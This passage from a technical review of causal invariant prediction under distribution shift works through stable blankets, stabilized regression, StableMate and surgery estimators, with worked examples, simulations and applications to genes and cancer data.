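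The running example fails the requirement if only c changes and it stays between −1 and 1. X2 then remains informative in every environment, and the predictor trained on all three features at c = 0 has a worst-case error of 4/9, below the 1/2 for {X1, X3}. If the noise in X2 can grow without bound, X2 becomes useless in the limit, which Kühne and colleagues show is enough to make the stable blanket the safest choice. They suggest that methods such as anchor regression, which targets the worst case over bounded shifts, may be preferable when shifts have a known form and limited size.

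### When the conditions fail

The condition on the graph matters even if interventions are strong. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which Y is a fair coin with two children, M and R. The follower controls M, which affects R. R equals Y when M = 0, and differs from Y with some probability below one half, say 10 percent, when M = 1.

R lies downstream of a shifted child, so the stable blanket is empty. With no features to use, the best prediction is always 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25. A better predictor uses the value of R as its prediction when M = 0 and predicts 0.9 or 0.1, depending on R, when M = 1. Its error is at most 0.09 in every environment. This predictor can use R because the follower can change M but not how R depends on Y and M.

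For regression, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the condition has some model in which another predictor beats the stable blanket in all environments considered. But every graph also has some model in which the stable blanket is optimal, for instance one in which the parents determine Y exactly. So when the condition fails, we cannot tell from the graph alone whether the stable blanket is the safest choice.

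Another example concerns functions that are stable even though the features they combine are not. Let Y have variance 1, and let the same shift δ affect two features:

- K = δ + Y + noise
- L = δ + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1. K is a shifted child, so the stable blanket is again empty and has an error of 1. Subtracting L from K cancels δ, so the predictor (K − L)/3 has an error of 2/3 in every training environment.

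This advantage depends on the two features continuing to shift together. If someone replaces K with independent noise, the error of (K − L)/3 rises to 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, which is 4/3 at δ = −1. When this intervention is possible, the stable blanket has the lower worst-case risk. But a follower who wants low predictions would not replace K, because at δ = −1 doing so raises the average prediction from 0 to 1/3. The leader would then do better with (K − L)/3, so a leader who knows the follower's aim may find the worst-case choice too cautious.

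### Simulated games

Kühne and colleagues simulate the game with five features. X1 and X2 are the parents of Y, X3 is a stable child, X4 is another child, and X5 is an effect of X4. The follower can shift X1 and X4. They train a neural network to find the follower's best intervention, subject to a bound b on the size of each shift, and average the results over ten runs.

In the linear version, the predictors can be computed exactly without training data. The parents give an error of 0.16 whatever the follower does. Based on the model's coefficients, the stable blanket {X1, X2, X3} has an error of about 0.083, so adding the stable child removes almost half of the error. A regression on all five features would have an error of only 0.016 if nobody intervened, but a constant shift of 1 in X4 would raise it to about 0.35. At b = 1, a follower who wants to hurt the leader can raise the error at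 least that high.

In the nonlinear version, the leader fits neural networks to 50,000 observations. The ranking is the same, but the errors from using the parents and the stable blanket rise slightly as b grows. For the parents, all of the increase between b = 0.25 and b = 1 comes from estimation error, because the follower can push the features to values where the fitted function is inaccurate. With more training data, this error rises less.

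For the stable blanket, about 80 percent of the increase occurs instead because the follower moves Y to values at which X3 measures it less precisely. Invariance fixes the distribution of Y given the features but not how often the features take uninformative values, so the risk of an invariant subset can still vary between environments.

### An experiment with a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues ran a test on physical data from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and pairs of infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The target was whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeded a threshold. The features were the three colour settings and the four readings at the second and third positions.

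The follower wanted to make the average prediction as low as possible, and could alter the two readings at the third position with an extra lamp and a polarizing filter. In training, the infrared reading there rose with the target, so it was a very useful feature. The follower could choose among up to 49 environments, some of which reversed that relation.

Only the predictor that used all seven features let the follower noticeably lower the average prediction. It also had the highest error when the follower had many environments to choose from. These results agree with the theory, but they come from a single device and one follower objective.

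The experiment also revealed a problem with the graph. Published information about the device suggested that, apart from the two readings under the follower's control, the sensors were related only through the colour settings. The stable blanket would then contain only those settings. But adding the two readings at the second position lowered the error, and statistical tests rejected the independence between sensors that the graph implied. The researchers suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light.

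A classifier that averages over stable and predictive subsets needed no graph. It tested all 128 subsets, and only the one containing the colour settings and the two readings at the second position passed both filters. The resulting predictor tied for the lowest error in the environments that the follower chose. A wrong graph can make the stable blanket too small, and data from several environments can reveal the mistake.

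### Hidden variables

*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the original definition of the stable blanket to graphs with hidden common causes. A two-headed arrow, A ↔ B, means that a hidden variable influences both A and B. The Markov blanket becomes larger, because a feature that shares a hidden cause with Y helps predict Y even if neither affects the other.

A shift can now reach Y through a chain of two-headed arrows. Kühne and colleagues, building on Xiang's construction, analyze this small graph:

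```
E → V ↔ U
    ↓   ↑
    W ↔ Y
```

U is a child of Y, and V is the shifted feature. U and V share a hidden cause, as do W and Y. The path E → V ↔ U ← Y has two colliders, V and U. To block it, we must leave out at least one of them, along with its descendants. We then take the Markov blanket of Y among the remaining features, which Xiang calls a stable frontier.

Removing V also removes its descendant W and leaves the frontier {U}, while removing U leaves {V, W}. Both sets are invariant, but their union is not, because including both V and U opens the chain. Which frontier predicts better depends on how strongly Y affects U. In a Gaussian version of the model, where Y has variance 1, Kühne and colleagues find that {V, W} has an error of 3/4 and {U} has an error of 1/(1 + a²), where a is the effect of Y on U. At a = 2, {U} is far better, with an error of 0.2, but at a = 1/2 it is slightly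 worse, at 0.8. The graph is the same in both cases, so a user needs data to choose between the frontiers.

Xiang uses the term "stable blanket" only when every permitted choice of colliders leads to the same frontier. The light tunnel does not meet this definition, but one of its frontiers contains all the others, and the averaging classifier selected that subset.

Some graphs have no frontier. Suppose a parent of Y shifts and also shares a hidden cause with Y. Leaving the parent out lets the shift reach Y directly, and including it opens the path through the hidden cause. The graph then doesn't guarantee that any subset is invariant, not even the set of parents.

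### Feedback loops

Xiang also allows causal cycles, such as price and supply affecting each other. Variables in a cycle all influence each other, so the construction treats each cycle as a unit. If a shift acts on any variable in a cycle that contains a child of Y, the user removes the whole cycle and everything downstream of it. The stable blanket then consists of the other variables in Y's own cycle, the remaining children of Y with their cycles, and the parents of all of these.

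This can remove many features at once. In one of Xiang's examples, the Markov blanket contains eight of the ten features. The environments shift a loop that includes one of Y's children, and the stable blanket keeps only three.

The result requires that no shift acts directly on the feedback loop containing Y. If Y is the price in a market where price and supply affect each other, a disruption to supply would violate this assumption.

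## What is gained by averaging over stable subsets?

The stable blanket requires a causal graph, which may be wrong. The subset search relies on a single subset, so one error in the invariance test can spoil its prediction. Pfister and colleagues propose stabilized regression, which needs no graph. It fits a regression to each of many subsets and averages the regressions that are both stable and predictive, so its prediction depends less on any one test error.

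### The algorithm

The estimator is a weighted average,

f(X) = Σ w_S · f_S(X_S),

where the sum runs over subsets S. Here f_S is a regression of Y on the features in S, fitted to the pooled data from all environments, and the weights w_S add up to 1. The weights come from the following steps:

1. If there are more than about 15 features, keep only those that correlate strongly with Y or that the Lasso selects.
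2. List all subsets of the remaining features, or draw a random sample of subsets.
3. Fit a regression for each subset and compute two scores. The stability score is the p-value of an invariance test, and the prediction score is the negative of the mean squared error.
4. Discard every subset whose stability score is below a cutoff.
5. Find the best predictor among the remaining subsets. Recompute its prediction score on many bootstrap samples, which are data sets drawn with replacement from the original one. Take a low quantile of these scores, such as the 1 percent quantile, as the prediction cutoff.
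6. Give equal weight to every remaining subset that reaches this cutoff, and no weight to any other.

The subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would return the best predictor found in step 5. Stabilized regression also keeps subsets whose higher error could be due to chance, and it keeps fewer of them as the sample grows. By a rough calculation for Gaussian residuals and the 1 percent quantile, a subset passes if its error is within about 19 percent of the best with 315 observations, and within about 9 percent with 1,250. With unlimited data only exact ties pass, and these normally give the same predictions, so any gain from averaging comes from having limited data.

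Pfister and colleagues report good results with stability cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.1. To build a predictor, they recommend keeping as many features as computing time allows and then trying every subset. Where that is too slow, about 1,000 random subsets were often enough. For the accompanying software, *Stabilizing Regression and Variable Selection* (Pfister, 2022) lists a default of 100 random subsets, so a user with ten features who doesn't change it tries fewer than a tenth of the 1,024 possible subsets.

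### Testing for stability

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Pfister and colleagues suggest two tests. One is the Chow test, which fits a regression separately in two environments and checks whether the coefficients are equal. With more than two environments, it requires several comparisons and a correction for multiple testing, so Pfister and colleagues recommend it for at most three.

The alternative is a resampling test, which divides the residuals by their overall size. The analyst simulates the exact distribution these scaled residuals would have if the subset were invariant, then checks whether the observed ones are unusual. The analyst chooses what to compare, for instance the mean residual in each environment.

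Both tests can detect the shifts in the running example, which Levene's test misses. A change in c moves both the intercept of every regression that includes X2 and the mean residuals. If the environments instead changed the amount of noise in X2, the coefficients would differ between environments but the mean residuals would stay at zero, so the Chow test could detect the change but a comparison of means could not. The software includes a version of the resampling test that also compares variances.

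### The gain in the running example

In the earlier case, c was so close to 0 in training that the test wrongly accepted the full set, and the subset search used the full set alone. If stabilized regression instead gives equal weight to the full set and {X1, X3}, its predictor is (5/12)·X1 + (1/6)·X2 + (5/12)·X3, which has an error of 0.375 + c²/36. The table compares the three predictors in new environments.

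| Shift c | {X1, X3} | Full set | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.11 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 11.4 | 3.15 |

The average has the lowest error of the three when |c| is between 0.71 and 2.12. Averaging halves the weight on X2, which halves the bias and divides the squared bias by four. Because some bias remains, the error of the average still grows without limit as the shift grows, and {X1, X3} is better when |c| is above 2.12.

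Averaging can also help when the test wrongly rejects {X1, X3}. The subset search then returns {X3}, with an error of 0.67. An equal average of the regressions on {X1} and {X3} has an error of 0.58, lower than the error of either regression alone, because the noise in the two features partly cancels.

These gains depend on the sample size. In both cases, the less accurate subset has 1.5 times the training error of the other. By the same rough calculation as before, it passes the prediction cutoff only with fewer than about 50 observations. With more data, the better-fitting subset gets all the weight, and stabilized regression makes the same mistake as the subset search.

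The test's errors on different subsets are also related. If the test cannot detect from the data that X2 shifts, it will tend to accept every subset that contains X2. With about 50 observations, four subsets could then pass both filters: {X1, X3}, {X1, X2}, {X2, X3} and the full set. Three of them contain X2, and its average weight is 0.31, barely below its 0.33 in the full set. Averaging reduces the damage only if most of the subsets that pass are actually stable.

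### Weights based on fit alone

Statisticians averaged regressions long before stabilized regression, but they usually based the weights on fit. Bayesian model averaging often uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes each additional coefficient. Akaike weights use a similar criterion with a different penalty, and other methods choose the weights that minimize prediction error. None of these methods considers which environment each observation came from.

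Suppose the running example has 100 observations, half with c = −1 and half with c = 1. The pooled error is 0.4 for the full set and 0.5 for {X1, X3}, so BIC gives the full set about 7,000 times as much weight. More data would increase this ratio, because the full set fits the pooled data better. But with a stability filter, more data would make the test more likely to detect the shift in X2 and reject the full set.

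Stability alone is not a good basis for the weights either. Averaging equally over all four invariant subsets, including the empty one, gives an error of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for {X1, X3}. Stabilized regression therefore also drops subsets that predict poorly, but only from among those that pass the stability test.

### Evidence on prediction

Pfister and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets. Each comes from a random linear model with 11 variables, including the target. Interventions shift the means of four of the other variables. Each data set has five training environments and ten test environments, with 250 observations per environment. The shifts lie between −1 and 1 in training and between −10 and 10 in testing, so the test environments are often much more extreme.

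They compared stabilized regression with four other methods:

- ordinary least squares on the pooled data
- the Lasso
- anchor regression, which adds a penalty when the residuals vary with the environment
- instrumental variables regression, computed as anchor regression with a penalty so large that the residuals can hardly vary with the environment at all

In 542 of the data sets, no child of the target shifted, so the stable blanket equaled the Markov blanket. All methods predicted about equally well, except instrumental variables regression, which did slightly worse. In the other 458, stabilized regression had the lowest errors, followed by instrumental variables regression. The remaining methods did not generalize to the test environments. Anchor regression failed because its penalty was tuned on the training environments, where the shifts were small.

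A second simulation had 1,001 variables and only 100 observations per environment. The Lasso first reduced the features to ten. The ranking was the same, and the lead over instrumental variables regression was larger.

These results are good evidence for stabilized regression when test shifts are much larger than training shifts, but weaker evidence for averaging itself. Pfister and colleagues attribute the lead over instrumental variables regression to averaging, because both methods aim for the same stable predictor. But the methods also differ in that only stabilized regression searches over subsets. The simulations did not include a comparison with the single best accepted subset, which would have isolated the effect of averaging. The light tunnel experiment cannot isolate that effect either, because only one subset passed both filters.

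The simulations also suited the method because all the models were linear and Gaussian, and the interventions only shifted means, which the chosen stability test compares. Pfister and colleagues leave nonlinear regression to future work.

### Separating stable from unstable features

Biologists often care less about the prediction than about which features are related to the target, and whether those relations hold under all conditions. Stabilized regression can rank the features for this purpose. Pfister and colleagues define three measures of a feature's importance:

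- the total weight of the subsets that contain it
- the average size of its regression coefficient across subsets
- the relative increase in the squared error when its values are randomly shuffled

To find unstable features, the analyst runs the method a second time without the stability filter and subtracts each feature's first importance score from its second. The difference is large for features that matter for prediction but not for stable prediction.

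In the running example, with plentiful data and clear shifts in c, the filtered version puts all its weight on {X1, X3}. By the total-weight measure, X1 and X3 therefore have importance 1 and X2 has importance 0. The unfiltered version puts all its weight on the full set, so every feature has importance 1. The difference between the unfiltered and filtered importances is 1 for X2 and 0 for the others, which correctly marks X2 as predictive but unstable.

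A ranking from a single data set can be partly accidental, so Pfister and colleagues add stability selection. This procedure repeats the whole analysis on many random subsamples and records how often each feature has a positive importance score, so "stability" here refers to subsamples, not environments. The analyst then keeps the features that score positive most often, using a threshold that limits the expected number of false selections to one.

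In the simulations, the filtered version recovered the stable blanket best, and the difference score best recovered the unstable part of the Markov blanket. Ordinary least squares recovered the Markov blanket as a whole but could not separate its stable and unstable features. These comparisons used only the data sets where each part contained at least one feature (386 of the 1,000 in the smaller simulation and 248 in the larger one).

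### Genes in mouse livers

Pfister and colleagues then applied the method to liver data from 57 inbred strains of mice, fed either a low-fat or a high-fat diet. The data contain 315 samples with protein levels for 3,939 genes. The two diets were the environments, and the target was the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol. The data include 16 of the 25 genes known to be in this pathway, which left 15 for the method to find besides Hmgcs1.

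The analysis kept the 50 genes most correlated with the target and drew 5,000 random subsets of at most six genes, out of about 18 million possible subsets. A plot shows how often each gene was selected as a stable predictor on one axis and as an unstable predictor on the other. Of the 19 genes the researchers labelled, ten belong to the cholesterol pathway, three belong to adjacent pathways, three have a plausible link to the cholesterol pathway and three have no clear relation to it. Some genes in such plots score highly on both axes, which means the test rejected their subsets only some of the time. Pfister and colleagues conclude that these genes are predictive but that the data cannot show whether they are stable.

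For a broader check, the researchers chose seven known pathways in which at least one comparison method could find a reasonable share of the genes. They used each gene in turn as the target and counted how many other genes from the same pathway each method found before making ten false selections. With measurements of mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein, stabilized regression usually did at least as well as the other methods and often better. With protein measurements, the differences were less clear, and ranking genes by correlation often did very well.

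This is evidence that the method finds related genes, but not that it correctly sorts them into stable and unstable, because pathway membership does not indicate whether a gene's relation to the target changes with diet. It also does not test prediction under a new diet.

### The StableMate alternative

Random sampling covers very little of the search space when there are many features. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *StableMate* that a few thousand subsets cannot represent all the possibilities, and that reducing the features to a few dozen beforehand may remove important ones. They also consider it inefficient to test stability before predictive accuracy, because stability is harder to compute.

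Their method, StableMate, therefore looks for predictive features first and then for stable ones among them. This order makes sense because the stable blanket lies within the Markov blanket. The method repeats the following steps many times, 2,000 times in the case studies:

1. Use the Lasso on a random half of the samples to pick a pool of features, for example 100.
2. Search the pool for the subset with the best BIC. The search alternates between adding and removing random groups of features, and it keeps a change if the score improves.
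3. Search within that subset for a smaller one that predicts well across environments.

The final predictor is a weighted average of the regressions from all the runs. To compute the weights, Deng and colleagues rank the runs by predictive accuracy and by stability, and multiply the two ranks. A run that ranks low on both still gets a little weight, whereas stabilized regression gives no weight to a subset that fails either filter.

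To decide which features matter, StableMate adds a dummy feature that has no effect on any regression. A real feature counts as predictive if the runs select it reliably more often than the dummy. A similar comparison labels each predictive feature as stable, unstable or undecided.

StableMate also measures stability differently. For each environment, it adds the error of a regression trained on the other environments to the error of one trained on that environment, and looks for the subset with the lowest total. This does not test invariance, and it can keep an unstable feature however much data there are. In the running example, suppose two equally large training environments have c = −τ and c = τ. The total for each environment is 2/3 + 4τ²/9 for the full set and 1 for {X1, X3}. StableMate would therefore keep X2 whenever τ is below 0.87, while the Chow test would reject the full set at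 any nonzero τ, given enough data. Keeping X2 is reasonable if future shifts will be about as small as those in training, but risky if they could be much larger.

### Comparing StableMate with the original

Deng and colleagues compared StableMate with stabilized regression on simulated linear models with 50, 100 and 200 features, using 100 data sets of each size. They trained the methods on three environments with 300 samples each and tested their predictions in a fourth. Both methods predicted better than ordinary least squares, the Lasso and random forests. StableMate had lower errors than stabilized regression, identified stable and unstable features more accurately and ran at least twice as fast.

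Some of this lead may come from how they ran stabilized regression. They kept a fifth of the features with the Lasso and then drew 20 random subsets per original feature. With 200 features, that is 4,000 out of about a trillion possible subsets of the 40 features kept. Pfister and colleagues reduced 1,000 features to ten in their own large simulation. Stricter screening might not have helped here, though, because each variable was linked to about five others, so the Markov blanket could easily have more than ten members.

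A more serious concern is that the benchmark, according to its description, applied stabilized regression's filters in the reverse of the published order. It first kept the most predictive subsets and then tested them for stability. In the running example with plentiful data, this order would keep only the full set and then reject it, leaving no subsets.

The simulated shifts were also large, between 2 and 10 in size, while the noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so most unstable features should have been easy to detect. The fourth environment's shifts came from the same range as those in training. The benchmark therefore does not show how StableMate performs when training shifts are weak or later shifts are much stronger.

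### Tests on cancer data

The best evidence from real data on how the stability filter affects prediction is a study of colon cancer. Deng and colleagues combined eight cohorts from seven countries, with 604 patients and 596 healthy controls, and predicted who had cancer from the abundance of 313 microbial species in stool. They tested on each cohort in turn after training on the other seven.

StableMate classified people slightly but significantly better when it used only stable species than when it used all predictive species. The two versions differ mainly in the stability filter, so comparing them measures the filter's contribution more directly than comparing unrelated methods would. The gain was probably small because the cohorts disagreed little. In the pooled analysis, most predictive species were stable and none was specific to a cohort. The stable version also beat logistic regression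 and the Lasso, but its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a random forest.

Deng and colleagues also used StableMate to pick 23 stable species and trained random forests on only these. Of the six species lists they compared, this one gave the highest average accuracy, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.818, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they had chosen the species using all eight cohorts, including the one held out for testing, so this figure is probably too high. The Lasso's list, also chosen using all eight cohorts, included 20 of StableMate's 23 species.

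Unstable features can be informative. When Deng and colleagues analyzed the Austrian cohort separately, the most predictive species was the bacterium *Prevotella copri*, which had a stability score close to zero. It was common in Austrian cancer patients and rare in Austrian controls, but in the Chinese and Japanese cohorts it was abundant in healthy people. Deng and colleagues suspect that diet explains the difference, because this species helps digest fibre.

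In a study of breast cancer, Deng and colleagues looked for genes that predict the activity of the estrogen receptor gene in both healthy and tumour tissue. A group of genes typical of basal cells, one of the cell types in breast tissue, was predictive but unstable. As the receptor gene's activity rose, the group's activity rose in healthy tissue but fell in tumours. They found the same reversal in two other collections of samples. This is more direct evidence of instability than pathway membership could be, because the relation itself changes in the new data.

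Their third study, of immune cells in brain tumours, shows that a gene's stability label can depend on the analysis. TNF appeared stable when they pooled cells from the core and the edge of the tumours, but unstable when they selected predictive genes at each location separately. They treated the pooled result as a false discovery.

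## Can using less of the stable information lower the worst-case error?

The stable blanket leaves out every feature downstream of a shifted child of Y, even if the feature's own equation never changes. Such a feature can still be informative about Y. One way to use it is to predict Y under a simulated intervention on the variables that shift. This adds stable information, but using all of it does not always give the lowest worst-case error.

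### Predicting under a simulated intervention

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) illustrates the idea with a hospital that predicts lung cancer from two features, chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking, which the hospital does not record, causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because they are at risk of heart disease. Prescription policies differ between hospitals, so aspirin use is a mutable variable, one whose equation changes between environments.

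Only the empty subset is invariant here. Aspirin use is a collider on the path E → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, and chest pain is a descendant of aspirin use, so including either one opens the path.

However, chest pain depends on cancer and aspirin in the same way at every hospital. To use this fact, we can predict cancer as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use to its observed value, whether or not the patient smokes. The notation for such an intervention is do(aspirin), and the prediction follows from

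P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor on the right depends on the prescription policy. Aspirin use affects how we interpret the patient's pain, but we no longer treat it as a sign that the patient smokes.

The general form of the prediction is E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)], where x_M contains the values of all the mutable variables and S′ is a subset of the other features. The simulated intervention removes every arrow into the mutable variables. Environments differ only through those arrows, so the predictor is the same in all of them. In the running example, X2 is the only mutable variable. Its value carries no information about Y once it is set from outside, so E[Y | X1, X3, do(X2)] is (X1 + X3)/2, the regression on the stable blanket.

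Subbaswamy and colleagues call their method the surgery estimator because it cuts arrows out of the graph. They prove that every regression on an invariant subset is also a surgery estimator, so the method works wherever an invariant subset does. It can also help when the equation for Y itself shifts, in which case no subset is invariant. In that case, the method ignores how common each value of Y was in training and uses only the way Y affects other features.

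The drawback is that someone has to supply a causal graph and say which variables are mutable. If some variables are hidden, the training data may also not be enough to determine what would happen under the intervention. An existing algorithm checks whether the data are enough for any given graph and returns a formula when one exists.

### Choosing the subset by validation error

The surgery estimator considers every subset S′ of the features that are not mutable. For each subset where the training data determine E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)], it fits this predictor and measures its error on held-out data from the training environments. It then returns the predictor with the lowest held-out error.

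Subbaswamy and colleagues call the result the optimal stable predictor. Their proof shows only that the search covers all stable predictors and returns the one with the lowest validation error. That predictor may still have a high error in the worst new environment.

In 500 simulated versions of the aspirin problem, the surgery estimator was the only method whose error stayed stable across new environments. The subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used all the features in 70 percent of the runs, although only the empty subset was invariant. Pooled regression was more accurate than either when the new environment was close to the training ones.

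Results on real data were mixed. The task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather in a season left out of the training data. Each season of two years was left out in turn, which gave eight cases. The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three cases, and anchor regression had the lowest or tied for it in the other five. The surgery estimator also had the highest worst-case error of the four methods tested, at 54.8, compared with 47.7 for pooled regression and 46.7 for anchor regression. The true causal graph was unknown, and a wrong guess about it could explain some of these errors.

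### When the whole stable set is best

In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ask which subset S′ gives the lowest worst-case error. Their stable set is the set of features whose own equations never change. Unlike the stable blanket, it can include features downstream of a mutable child of Y. They assume that the graph has no cycles or hidden variables and that the equation for Y stays the same.

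Their first result is that using the whole stable set gives the lowest worst-case error among predictors of the form E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)] if no stable child of Y is downstream of a mutable child. The same graphical condition appears in the optimality result for the stable blanket. The two results agree because, under this condition, the simulated intervention drops out of the formula and leaves an ordinary regression on the stable blanket, as in the running example.

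If the condition fails, the argument behind the adversarial theorem no longer works, because it needs a predictor whose risk stays the same when the relation between Y and the mutable variables changes. The risk of a predictor that depends on x_M may change.

### An example where less is better

Suppose Y, X_M and X1 each take the value 0 or 1. Y causes X_M, and Y and X_M both cause X1. Only the equation for X_M changes between environments. Y equals 1 with probability 0.2. When X_M = 0, X1 always equals 1 if Y = 1, and equals 1 with probability 0.25 if Y = 0. When X_M = 1, X1 is uninformative about Y.

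The stable set is {X1}, and we can compute E[Y | X1, do(X_M)] with Bayes' rule:

- If X_M = 0 and X1 = 1, the prediction is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5.
- If X_M = 0 and X1 = 0, the prediction is 0.
- If X_M = 1, the prediction is 0.2.

The alternative predictor leaves out X1. Under the intervention, X_M alone gives no information about Y, so this predictor always predicts 0.2. The table shows the mean squared error of both predictors under the four deterministic rules a new environment could use to set X_M.

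| Rule for X_M | Error using X1 | Error of the constant 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| always 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| equal to Y | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| opposite of Y | 0.082 | 0.160 |

The predictor that uses X1 does worst when X_M equals Y. Every case with Y = 1 then has X_M = 1, where X1 is uninformative and the prediction is only 0.2. Every case with Y = 0 has X_M = 0, where a quarter of the predictions are 0.5. X_M reveals Y perfectly here, but the predictions don't reflect this because the formula is based on the assumption that X_M is set independently of Y.

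The constant 0.2 has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor, because when X_M is always 1, neither feature is informative and no predictor can have an error below 0.16. This fits the theory of the stable blanket, which is empty here because X_M is a shifted child of Y and X1 is downstream of X_M. The distribution of Y given X1 is not stable, even though the equation for X1 is.

The constant predictor has a lower error only when the rule that sets X_M is fairly extreme. Let a be the probability that X_M = 1 when Y = 1, and b the same probability when Y = 0. The predictor that uses X1 then has an error of 0.10 + 0.078a − 0.018b, which is above 0.16 only if a exceeds about 0.77. If a coin flip sets X_M, the error is 0.13. Leaving X1 out therefore lowers accuracy in most environments to guard against a few.

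The graph alone does not determine whether leaving out a stable feature will help. The earlier example of a fair coin Y with children M and R has the same graph, but the predictor that uses the stable feature, E[Y | R, do(M)], beat the stable blanket in every environment. The condition of Liu and colleagues is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the whole stable set to be best.

Hidden variables can cause a similar problem. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a chain V → Z → Y in which V is mutable and a hidden variable H influences both V and Y. No subset is invariant, but simulating an intervention on V gives a stable predictor that depends only on Z. They state that this predictor minimizes the worst-case error, but it does not in the following example. Let H be 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and let Z almost always equal V. When Z = 1, Y equals H. When Z = 0, Y is noise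 with mean 0 and variance 1/9. The stable predictor is 1/4 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = 0, and its error is about 0.22 in a new environment that sets V equal to H. Predicting 1/3 instead of 1/4 when Z = 1 keeps the error at or below about 0.19 in every environment.

### How validation error can pick the wrong subset

In the example with X1 and X_M, the surgery estimator would use X1 if the training environment set X_M by a coin flip, since 0.13 is below 0.16. Kühne and colleagues give another example where the rule fails, with a much larger gap in training error.

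The graph is the same, but Y takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. When the mutable variable X2 is 1, X1 is 1 if Y is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. When X2 is 0, X1 is a coin flip. The stable blanket is again empty, so its predictor is the mean of Y, which is 0. The predictor that uses X1 is 0 when X2 = 0. When X2 = 1, it is 1/2 if X1 = 1 and −1 if X1 = 0.

In training, X2 is 1 in three quarters of the cases where Y is −1 or 1 and one quarter of those where Y is 0. This makes X1 informative in most of the cases where a constant prediction of 0 would be wrong. In the first new environment, X2 is 1 only when Y = 0. In the second, X2 is always 0.

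| Environment | Error using X1 | Error of the constant 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| New: X2 = 1 only if Y = 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| New: X2 always 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The surgery estimator picks the predictor that uses X1, and that predictor has the higher worst-case error. Kühne and colleagues compute these errors from the exact distributions, so more data would not change the choice.

Many users would still prefer the predictor that uses X1, because it lowers the error by 5/12 in the training environment and raises it by only 1/12 in the worst new one. Worst-case risk does not account for the improvement in the training environment, which is one reason to consider worst-case regret instead.

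### Estimating the worst-case error

Liu and colleagues replace validation error with an estimate of each subset's worst-case error. Their method has five steps:

1. Learn the relevant parts of the causal graph from the training environments, including which variables are mutable. This requires every mutable variable to have shifted between at least two training environments.
2. If no stable child of Y is downstream of a mutable child, return the whole stable set.
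3. Otherwise, estimate E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)] for each candidate subset S′. To simulate the intervention, shuffle the values of the mutable variables across the observations, which breaks their relation to Y. Then generate new values for the features downstream of them from fitted equations, and regress Y on S′ and the mutable variables.
4. Train a neural network that sets the mutable variables as a function of their parents, so as to make the predictor's error as large as possible. The downstream features again come from the fitted equations.
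5. Return the subset with the smallest maximum error.

Step 4 considers only deterministic rules for the mutable variables, and Liu and colleagues prove that this is enough. With a single mutable variable, a random rule produces an average of the errors at that variable's possible values, for given values of its parents. A rule that always picks the value with the largest error therefore produces an error at least as large. So in the example with X_M and X1, we only need to check the four rules in the table. The largest errors are 0.178 with X1 and 0.160 without it, so the method would leave X1 out. It would also make the right choice in the example of Kühne and colleagues, where setting X2 to 1 only if Y = 0 is the worst rule for the predictor that uses X1.

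With real data, the estimate depends on the fitted equations. The neural network may push the mutable variables to values that were rare in training, where those equations are unreliable, and the estimated error may then be too high. The network may also fail to find the worst rule, which would make the estimate too low. The method compares only predictors of the form E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)], so another kind of predictor could have a lower worst-case error.

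### Searching over equivalence classes

Training a neural network for every subset is slow, but many subsets give the same predictor. Suppose Y affects A, which affects B, and neither feature is mutable or has any other connection. Once we know A, B adds no information about Y, so {A} and {A, B} are equivalent and we need to evaluate only one of them.

Liu and colleagues remove the mutable variables from the graph, then call two subsets equivalent if they share a set of features that d-separates Y from the rest of their features. Equivalent subsets have the same worst-case error.

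The number of classes depends on the shape of the graph. A single chain of ten features starting at Y has 11 classes, compared with 1,024 subsets. If the ten features form five separate chains of two, there are 3⁵ = 243 classes. If all ten are directly connected to Y, no two subsets are equivalent, so the method does not reduce the search. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of classes grows only polynomially with the number of features when most features lie on a few chains and the number of features with more than two neighbours grows at most logarithmically.

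Their algorithm finds the classes recursively. It starts with the features directly connected to Y and tries every way of including some and leaving out the others. For each choice, it finds which of the remaining features are still informative about Y and repeats the procedure with those. It does not require the direction of every arrow, because all graphs that imply the same independences have the same classes.

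### Results on simulated and real data

Liu and colleagues compared their method with nine others. The table shows the largest mean squared error in any test environment, averaged over repetitions, for four of the methods.

| Data | All features | Subset search | Surgery estimator | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, condition holds | 1.336 | 1.211 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Simulated, condition fails | 1.861 | 1.254 | 1.101 | 1.079 |
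| Alzheimer's disease | 1.399 | 1.165 | 1.069 | 0.890 |
| Mouse blood cells | 1.227 | 1.253 | 1.071 | 0.952 |

The comparison with the surgery estimator is the most informative. Liu and colleagues found no official code for the estimator, so they adapted their own method to select the subset by its error in two or three validation environments. The two methods therefore fit the same kind of predictor and differ mainly in how they choose the subset.

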